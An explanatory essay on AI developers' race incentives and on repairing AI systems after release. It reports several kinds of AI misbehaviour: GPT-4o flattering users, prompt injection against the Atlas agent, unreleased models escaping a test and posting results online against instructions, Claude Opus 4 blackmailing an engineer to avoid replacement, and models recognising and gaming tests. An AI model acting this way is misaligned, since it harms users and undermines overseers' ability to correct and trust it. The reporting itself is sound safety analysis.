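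ChatGPT's early lead has brought it a very large number of users but has not kept rivals out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer did. OpenAI claimed more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in October 2025. But ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from about 87 per cent to about 65 per cent in the year to January 2026, according to the web-traffic company Similarweb, and Google's Gemini took most of the difference.

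Developers have several ways to make users harder to win away:

- **Stored personal data.** Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, so a new chatbot starts out knowing less about that person. In March 2026 Anthropic released a tool for copying another chatbot's memories into its own, which lowers this cost.
- **Distribution.** Most people use whatever their phone or office software offers. Apple added ChatGPT to its Siri assistant in 2024, then agreed in January 2026 to base its own models on Google's Gemini. In 2025 an American judge who had found that Google illegally protected its search monopoly barred it from making exclusive distribution deals, including for Gemini.
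- **Developer tools.** Programs that let a model work directly on a company's code become part of how its engineers work. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its coding tool was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its general release.

People can also grow attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

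Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year and had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. Late in 2025 the press reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A developer that needs $40 billion has to sell 10 per cent of the company if investors value it at $400 billion after the sale, but only 5 per cent if they value it at $800 billion. A lead of a few months is therefore valuable if the company sells shares during it, even if a rival soon catches up, because the money can pay for computers that the company keeps.

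### A lead in research

Being first could also bring an advantage that doesn't depend on customers. If AI models can do much of the work of AI research, the developer with the best model will improve it fastest, and its lead may grow.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the gains from being first during what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. He measures capability over this period on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that the same computing power produces research ten times as fast at the end as at the start. At full speed, the whole period takes 18 months, with the first half of the scale taking about 15 months.

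If a rival follows the same path three months behind, then by Gan's formula the leader has covered only about 4 per cent of the scale when the rival starts, and the rival is only halfway when the leader finishes. The rival is still three months behind, so the lead is worth a lot only if the leader can do something in those three months that the rival can't undo later. Gan assumed the tenfold speed-up rather than measuring it.

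A software vendor had to ship its program to gain from being early, whereas an AI developer can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside knows it exists. The pressure to hurry therefore applies to training and internal use as well as to release. Customers' payments for released models also help buy the computers that research needs.

### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple, often-cited model of how the rewards for being first affect safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster.

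Teams also differ in how much they mind losing to each other, which is called enmity in the model. A team with no enmity is as happy for a rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself, while a team with full enmity considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Each values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. A team's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster if it wins. If the leader chooses 0.6, the follower can win by choosing a little under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, and letting the leader win would be worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so the follower cuts its safety and wins. If the leader chooses 0.4, the follower would have to go just below 0.2 to win, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, so it gains nothing by undercutting. The safest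 level at which the leader can be sure of winning is therefore 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

In this version of the model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the teams are level and know it, neither takes any safety precautions. With full enmity (1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

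*Racing to the precipice* reports that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger of an AI disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also rises when teams know more about each other. But in the paper's model, each team makes one choice and can't change it after seeing what the others do. Real companies can react, and that can reverse the finding about information.

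### How Gan separates the prize from the shared risk

Gan compares how quickly companies develop AI when they compete and when a common rule limits them all. In his main example, three competing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent.

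AI developers have two incentives to go faster. A developer that arrives early is more likely to win the commercial prize. Each developer also considers only its own share of the damage its speed may cause, even though a catastrophe would destroy every developer's business. Software vendors create a similar externality when attackers use their products against strangers.

In the example, each developer is worth 1 unit if no catastrophe happens, and the winner gets 3 more. Three equal developers each have a one-in-three chance of winning, so each has an expected total of 2 units. Arriving one month before the others raises a developer's chance from about 33.3 to 35 per cent. The increase is worth 0.05 units, or 2.5 per cent of the developer's expected total. Getting the money a month sooner adds another 0.25 per cent, for a combined gain of 2.75 per cent.

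If all three developers arrived a month earlier at this speed, the extra risk of catastrophe would reduce their expected payoffs by about 8.3 per cent. If only one did, it would add a third of that risk and reduce its own expected payoff by about 2.75 per cent. That loss equals what it would gain by arriving earlier, so no developer wants to speed up or slow down alone. But if a common rule slowed all three by a month, each would keep the same chance of winning the prize. Each would lose 0.25 per cent by waiting and gain 8.3 per cent from the lower risk of catastrophe, so they would agree to keep slowing down.

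Gan's other cases show how much the result depends on the strength of the contest.

| Case | Computing power used for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as strong | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Contest twice as strong | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
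| Common rule, delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row is close to a pause. Capability still advances because Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, and safety research continues throughout.

The 18-month race arises even without lasting lock-in, from a contest in which a lead gives only a moderate advantage. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has only a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize. A three-month lead, about the gap Epoch measured for open-weight models, would raise a developer's chance from 33 to about 38 per cent.

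Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. He argues that if developers race that fast and knowingly accept that much risk, impatience and shared risk can't explain their behaviour, and something must reward arriving early.

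Developers may instead believe the risk is low. Gan reports that if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, impatience and shared risk are enough to make developers go that fast, even without a contest. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of very bad outcomes are 5 to 10 per cent. The surveys asked a broader question than Gan's model addresses, but a company that applied these estimates to its own work could behave exactly like a racer in the model without caring about the prize.

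The share attributed to each force also depends on the order in which Gan removes them. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it after the shared-risk problem closes only 39 per cent. The average is 65 per cent. At a lower full-speed risk of 25 per cent, the figures are 69 and 20 per cent, and the average is 44. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the risk will accept three times as much risk for the same gain in its chance of winning the prize.

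If one of the three developers slows down alone to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as when the same rule covers everyone. By the same reasoning, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

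Racing would also stop if every developer published its findings immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. Developers already imitate each other quickly, which has part of the same effect, but they keep much of their best work private.

### When rivals can hold each other back

In Gan's model, each developer picks one research share and keeps it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady pace that neither firm controls. There is no danger while the more advanced firm has not moved ahead of safety research. Once it does, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and in the general model the risk can grow with its lead.

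An example with invented numbers illustrates the result. Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and that safety advances at half that speed. If both firms race, each gains about 10 per cent a year. If both keep to the safe pace, each gains about 5 per cent, so racing earns each firm an extra 5 per cent a year. If outpacing safety carries a constant risk of disaster below 5 per cent a year, both prefer to race, and no agreement to hold back can last.

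When the risk is above 5 per cent a year, both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but each may still race if it expects the other to. If one firm is slightly ahead and its rival races regardless, the leader can slow to the safe pace and keep both out of danger until the rival catches up. But slowing halves the leader's own 20 per cent growth, while the rival's progress hurts it just as much as before, so the leader will slow down only if the risk is above 10 per cent a year.

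| Yearly risk when ahead of safety | What the firms can end up doing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing, or keeping to the safe pace |
| Above 10% | Keeping to the safe pace |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a race can keep both firms at the safe pace, since each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, the thresholds in the example would fall to 2 and 4 per cent, because firms would lose so little by holding back.

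Restraint is harder when progress is hidden, because a firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond. In the example, if future profits lose value at 20 per cent a year and the risk is 6 per cent, both firms keep to the safe pace as long as each learns what the other is doing within about 17 months. If the risk is 5.2 per cent, each must learn within about three months. An outside evaluator who could see unreleased models would shorten the time this takes.

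This conclusion about information differs from Armstrong and colleagues' because firms can now react to each other. A team that chooses only once is less careful when it knows a rival is close behind, but the same knowledge helps firms that can punish cheating. The results also assume that the firms agree about the size of the risk. If one thinks it is 2 per cent and the other 12 per cent, the first will want to race whatever the second does.

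In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a harsher case in which a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. This always happens if the firms have too little trust that the other is rational. With more trust they may stop at once, and with a lot of trust two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

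### Whether more competitors make it worse

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work. Safety lowers the chance of what the economists call doom. In the model, if the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, a larger part goes to speed and doom becomes more likely.

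When there are enough firms, they race even though each expects a loss. Suppose there are five firms, the winner's prize is worth 50, and AGI brings a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. A firm in the race has a one-in-five chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, so its expected gain is 7. Its expected loss from a catastrophe is 30, which leaves it 23 worse off on average. If it drops out and the others carry on with the same risk, its expected loss is 30. It therefore stays in the race, though it would prefer that nobody raced. Dziuda, an economist at UChicago Harris, says in an article from the public policy school (2026) that such firms may as well take part and hope to win.

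The same article says this could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. Asking for rules doesn't prove that they are sincere, since a firm could also do so to keep out smaller rivals.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly makes its competitors slow down too. Gan is less optimistic. He finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to lose, and by speeding up if it is smaller. His main example lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so a small slowdown by one firm has no effect on the others.

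His results on the number of developers also depend on whether each new one adds its own risk. If total risk at a given speed is the same however many developers there are, two developers put 11 per cent of their computing power into research, three put 50 per cent, and four or five put in as much as they can. If each new developer adds its own risk, each may do less research as the number grows, but total risk still rises in every case he calculated.

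Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, had earlier reached the opposite result with a different model. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. All of them choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless one determines which levels are possible. Polborn later co-wrote a paper in which extra competitors make a race more dangerous, which shows how much such results depend on the assumptions. A government that merged AI companies because of one of these models would be relying on details that nobody has measured.

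### People playing a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how 338 people, matched in pairs, behaved in a simplified race. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew when it would finish.

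Players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and their own Unsafe choices made one more likely. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and players reached it only by choosing Unsafe every time. Someone in the 60 per cent group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

The researchers registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. The first was that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, but the registered test found almost no difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. The second was that people who generally dislike risk, as measured in a separate task, would choose Unsafe less often, but the results showed no statistically significant effect.

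The strongest of the other patterns Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players copied each other. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it in the next round were nearly twice as high. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next than the player who was ahead. That result was barely statistically significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the effect of being behind disappeared or reversed. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

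They also built a model in which four simple strategies spread according to their payoffs. It roughly reproduced the behaviour of the three groups, but it fitted best with a lot of random variation and almost no influence from the payoffs, so it is weak evidence that the players were reasoning strategically.

The setback in the experiment hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe in the race models hits everyone, and most of the harm from an insecure camera falls on strangers. The experiment therefore can't show whether people take more risks when others bear the harm. It does suggest that people take risks in a race even when they alone would bear the harm, and that a rival's behaviour may affect their choices more than the size of the risk does.

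### What the models can show about companies

A model can show that a set of incentives is enough to produce a race, which is useful when people doubt that sensible companies would do something so dangerous. But different models can fit the same behaviour, so a model can't establish that its incentives explain what real companies do. Developers might move fast because they are chasing a prize, because they think the risk is small, or because they are impatient to sell a good product.

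Some of the assumptions could be checked. If arriving early brings large rewards, a developer that launches a better model a few months before its rivals should still have more customers or better models a year later. Market data could test the claim about customers. The claim about research is harder to test, because developers don't publish how much their unreleased models speed up their work. There is no historical record for estimating the most important number in all these theoretical models, the chance of a catastrophe at a given speed of development.

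A company is also more complex than a player in a game, because its directors, investors and employees disagree and it makes many decisions over several years. The experiment's participants risked a small payment in a few minutes of play, while a chief executive can lose a company or a reputation.

The models leave out customers almost entirely. Gan's payoffs include no revenue from selling AI services during the takeoff period, so he can't say whether losing subscribers would push a developer to hurry. In the models of catastrophe, the disaster ends the game. None of them lets a firm release a faulty system, see what goes wrong and repair it, which is the choice software vendors face most often.

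## Whether an AI system can be repaired after release

Software vendors can release early because they can repair later, and for many AI models repair looks even easier. Most people use a frontier model through the developer's servers, so a change there reaches all of them at once, without waiting for a hospital to install an update or a phone maker to distribute one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

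On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

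To update a model, OpenAI has it answer many prompts, scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several measures, such as whether an answer is correct and safe. The April update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main measure, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

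Before the launch, the automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation generally looked good. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it. But some of the employees who spend time talking to each new model disliked the change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and the launch process had no test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

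OpenAI launched the update despite vague misgivings, because test results were good and trial users had liked it. It later said that launching it was the wrong call.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

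OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testers' opinions, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. Outsiders can check only the last of these changes. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

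An AI developer took five days to reverse an update that had made its model flatter users. Few software vendors have repaired every copy of a product that quickly. But people noticed the flattery because it was in every conversation. If the update had made medical advice slightly worse, it might have stayed in place for months. The user trial was also misleading, because customers liked the flattery at first. Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad encouragement.

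*Patching the Cloud* predicts that vendors who run their own software will release it earlier and with more defects. The launch fits that prediction, though one episode can't confirm it.

### Why retraining differs from a patch

Going back to an earlier version of a model works only if that version lacked the fault, and it loses the update's other improvements. To keep them, a developer has to retrain the model.

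A programmer can add a missing password check without changing the rest of the program. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and no small group of them holds its tendency to flatter. Training shifts many weights at once, so correcting one behaviour can unintentionally change others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. Researchers at OpenAI later found that a small amount of training on good examples largely reversed the effect, so corrections can also spread widely.

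This makes testing the expensive part of a repair. Suppose a model has 500 behaviours that users care about, and each retraining has a 0.2 per cent chance of spoiling any one of them. The chance that it spoils at least one is about 63 per cent. If the developer tests 450 of the 500, there is still about a 10 per cent chance that an update spoils one of the other 50 unnoticed before launch. Over ten updates, that chance rises to about 63 per cent. Sycophancy was one of the behaviours left untested before the April 2025 update.

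Developers often repair an AI system without changing the model itself, by editing the system prompt or adding a filter that blocks certain answers. These repairs are quick and can be precise, but the underlying tendency remains in the model and may reappear in situations the repairs don't cover.

### A fault with no final repair

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the system obeys them instead of its user. In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with an agent, a program that can click and type for its user. Researchers demonstrated prompt injections against it within days, so Atlas did not have the initial months without discovered vulnerabilities that Clark and colleagues found for new software.

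In December 2025, OpenAI conceded in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. In a demonstration OpenAI published, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI now trains a model to find such attacks on its own agent, then retrains the agent to resist them and strengthens the safeguards around it. It has already sent one retrained version to every Atlas user. A retrained model is as easy to distribute as a software patch, but it may only make an attack less likely to succeed, whereas a correct patch completely closes a particular hole on every machine that installs it. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000, attackers who try it on a million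 agents will still succeed 100 times, down from 10,000.

In Arora and colleagues' model of release dates, the vendor pays for a repair once, whereas a developer keeps paying to address prompt injection for as long as it offers the product. OpenAI expects to work on the problem for years. Users do some of the work too, as OpenAI advises them to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check its requests for confirmation and give it narrow instructions.

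The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that this shifts responsibility to users. People can learn to recognise a scam, but only the developer can fix its model. The objection is fair, though developers can limit the damage even if they can't remove the fault. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, and ordinary software, which engineers can repair, controls that access. However, restricting an agent's access also limits what it can do for its user.

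### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model loses control of each copy when someone downloads it. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that one of Google's Gemma models had invented a criminal accusation against her. Google removed the models from a website where people could try them, but anyone who had downloaded the files kept them. Meta had a similar problem in 2023, when the files for its first LLaMA model leaked within about a week of their release to approved researchers.

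A developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. Windows users could also ignore Microsoft's patches, although most wanted them and had only put off installing them. Someone who wants a model without its safeguards has a reason to refuse the repair or undo it. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

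Open weights also have advantages for repair. A company that runs its own copy can fix it without waiting for the developer, and a bad update like the one to GPT-4o can't change that copy overnight. Outside researchers can examine the model for faults. These advantages help careful users protect themselves, but they don't help people harmed by careless or malicious users.

### Security added to a spreading standard

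Faults can also occur in the connections between a model and other programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools. For example, a developer can write a small program called an MCP server for a calendar, and any AI application that follows the standard can then use the calendar through it. Anthropic announced the standard in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) and released ready-made servers with it, including ones for GitHub, where programmers share code, and Puppeteer, which controls a web browser.

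The first revision of the Model Context Protocol, four months after launch, added a full framework for authorization, the rules that decide who may use a server, according to the protocol's changelog (2025). At launch, servers ran mainly on the user's own computer, where such rules matter less, which partly excuses the omission. In June 2025 the protocol added protection against malicious servers that try to collect other services' access passes, along with a page of security advice. A fifth version tightened authorization again in July 2026. By then, developers were downloading the standard's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

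Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. According to UpGuard's timeline, the server apparently had a bug from the start that could show one organisation's data to another. Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline at once and fixed it, then told customers on 16 June. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. No attacker was involved and the bug was easy to fix, but the fix could not undo any exposure of customer data in the 34 days after launch.

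Later surveys suggest that many owners of MCP servers did not follow the new rules. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 servers online, 41 per cent of which let callers use their tools without proving who they were. Some of these may offer only public information and need no check. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the sign-in method the standard had adopted, and found at least one flaw in each. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of the servers it had confirmed disappeared within three days, which makes it hard to find someone to warn.

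Revising a standard doesn't repair the programs already built on it. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported the same type of fault to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, a French government directorate and an Indonesian city. Each had to fix its own server. He says that five US federal government servers still have open findings. The maker of a faulty component that many companies share can pay for one repair and copy it, but when a standard makes the same mistake easy for everyone, each team has to pay for its own repair.

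Anthropic has declined to make at least one central repair. In April 2026 the security company Ox Security claimed that a design decision in the official kits could let attackers run commands on up to 200,000 installations. Anthropic called this "expected behavior" and left individual projects to protect themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. Ox sells security products, so it has a reason to choose the largest number. Still, Anthropic's position resembles Microsoft's in the 1990s, when stricter rules would have made work harder for outside developers.

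Models can also keep old faults in use. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs into sessions in which AI coding agents installed or suggested abandoned servers. In 98 per cent of these sessions, the agent seems to have taken the server's name from its training data. The servers included Anthropic's original ones for GitHub and Puppeteer. The maintainers stopped supporting these early servers in May 2025 and will not patch four serious vulnerabilities in them, yet developers and their agents have downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. In one session the agent looked up the package, found that it was out of date and installed it anyway. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used these vulnerabilities.

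Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow thinks developers are unlikely to update their models' weights to correct outdated package names, because of the expense. However, OpenAI retrains its models often, so the obstacle is probably that correcting a few names doesn't justify retraining. The makers of coding agents could block the packages with ordinary software, but Cohen notes that this works only if all of them do it.

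The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spread first and gained much of its security afterwards, as Anderson would have expected. The project began that work much sooner than Microsoft did, however, and in November 2026 it adopted a fixed schedule under which only critical fixes may enter the standard in the last month before a release. Proposals that aren't ready have to wait for the next release.

### The case for releasing gradually

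OpenAI has long argued that early release can make AI safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual series of releases would give people and institutions time to understand the changes and adapt. Developers would learn from real use while models were still weak, and the world would avoid a sudden jump to a very powerful system that nobody had experience running. OpenAI had tried something like this in 2019, when it published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months and watched for misuse of the smaller ones before releasing the largest.

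In both accounts of its faults, OpenAI makes a version of the argument for repairing AI systems after release. After the GPT-4o update, the company wrote that its tests can't predict every issue and that real-world use helps it spot the subtle ones. Its post on Atlas recommends putting real systems under pressure, reacting to failures and shipping fixes.

Simple arithmetic supports staged release for common faults. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, a developer that tests 5,000 conversations before release has only a 39 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If the developer then releases the model to 1 per cent of its users, who hold five million conversations, the fault appears about 500 times, compared with 50,000 times in a full release. When each case is mild and the developer can withdraw the model, it is reasonable to accept 500 cases to find the fault.

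Even with a gradual release, the developer has to recognise the problems that appear. OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update was a gradual release, but it failed because OpenAI measured whether users liked the answers. Also measuring whether people made worse decisions would have taken longer and cost more, so a developer in a hurry might skip it.

### Harm that comes too early or can't be undone

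Gradual public release cannot prevent harm that happens before release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In one, models broke into Hugging Face during a test. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew this model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. Transformer estimates that the public learned of the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

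Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. An AI agent can act on other people's computers while it is being tested, so it can cause harm before release. The software argument assumed that a vendor's unfinished product harms nobody until customers have it, which is mostly true of a spreadsheet.

The argument for moving gradually can still hold if developers also apply it inside the company. A new model could start with few tools and no internet access, and gain more only as testers learn how it behaves. OpenAI's withdrawal shows that a developer can step back at this stage too, though one of its employees remarked that doing so reduced internal acceleration. Each time a company steps back, it loses some of the research lead it wants.

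Some harm also can't be repaired. Transformer reports that researchers worry about a model copying itself to a server outside its developer's control. Changes to the official model wouldn't affect that copy, just as Google can't change the Gemma files on a stranger's computer. Similarly, if a model helps someone make a weapon, shutting it down won't make that person forget what they learned.

A trial release without incidents is weak evidence that a system is safe from very rare disasters. Suppose that one conversation in ten million leads to a catastrophe. A trial of five million conversations has a 39 per cent chance of causing at least one, so the developer may learn of the danger only after the harm is done. There is a 61 per cent chance that the trial causes none, and the developer may then expand to 500 million conversations, where it should expect about 50 catastrophes.

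Whether early release is sensible therefore depends on the harm.

| Harm | Can the developer undo it? | What early release offers |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, a bad tone, needless refusals | Largely, in a hosted model | Fast discovery at low cost |
| An agent's mistakes with files or messages | Sometimes | Useful lessons if the agent has little access |
| Private data shown to strangers | No, though it can stop further leaks | Useful only with few users and unimportant data |
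| Serious help with weapons, or a model that copies itself | No | Little, since the first case may be the disaster |
| Any fault in an open-weight model | Only in copies whose owners accept the repair | Lessons for the next model |

OpenAI's argument is strongest for the first two rows. Most user complaints are about faults of this kind, and a developer that held back a release until it had found them all would probably wait a long time and still miss some. For the harms in the fourth row, critics are right that safeguards have to work before anyone gets access, including employees.

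Developers of open-weight models could run a new model on their own servers for a few months before publishing its files. They would find many of the common faults while they could still fix them for everyone. But during those months, programmers who want a model they can keep may build on a rival's, and a developer that expects them to stay with the rival has a reason to publish on the first day.

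## Who can judge AI safety and who pays when it fails

Unlike the buyer of a router, a company that wants an AI model to read its invoices can check part of the model's quality itself. If the model misreads one invoice in 100, a trial on 1,000 old invoices should turn up about ten mistakes, and the company can run the same trial on a competing model. But the trial won't show whether the model would help a stranger write a computer virus, or whether it would do something disastrous once in ten million requests. To judge those risks, buyers have to rely on developers, outside testers and people who rate AI companies.

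### System cards and tests that models recognise

Most large developers publish a system card with each new model, describing the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they added. Some cards are frank about bad results. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described a test set in a fictional office, where the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of trials. Few software vendors publish anything like this about their products.

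The developer still chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what to publish. Developers also use different tests, so a buyer can't easily compare their cards.

Tests can also mislead the developer. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one set of automated audits, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

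Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 1,000 test conversations, the developer should see about 20 failures. If it recognises 80 per cent of them, failures can appear only in the other 200, and the developer sees about four. The measured failure rate is then 0.4 per cent, a fifth of the true rate. The developer could correct for this if it knew how many tests the model had recognised, but when a model recognises a test, its output may not mention this.

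Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar fault. Their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI model can learn this kind of behavior in training without anyone intending it.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026) to help people compare companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

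| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

The column on existential safety covers companies' plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. Nobody did better than D+.

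The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey took the bottom four places. Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions, but not answering also lowers a company's score, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so the index partly measures agreement with the institute. Mistral, which publishes its models for anyone to download, said the framework didn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

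Buyers also need to know what the overall grade leaves out. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba overall, but both Chinese companies did better on current harms, the area closest to what a customer would experience. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes the grades as useful for judging a vendor's governance. They don't certify how safely a given model performs, so a hospital choosing a model to write up doctors' notes still needs to know how often the model gets a dose wrong.

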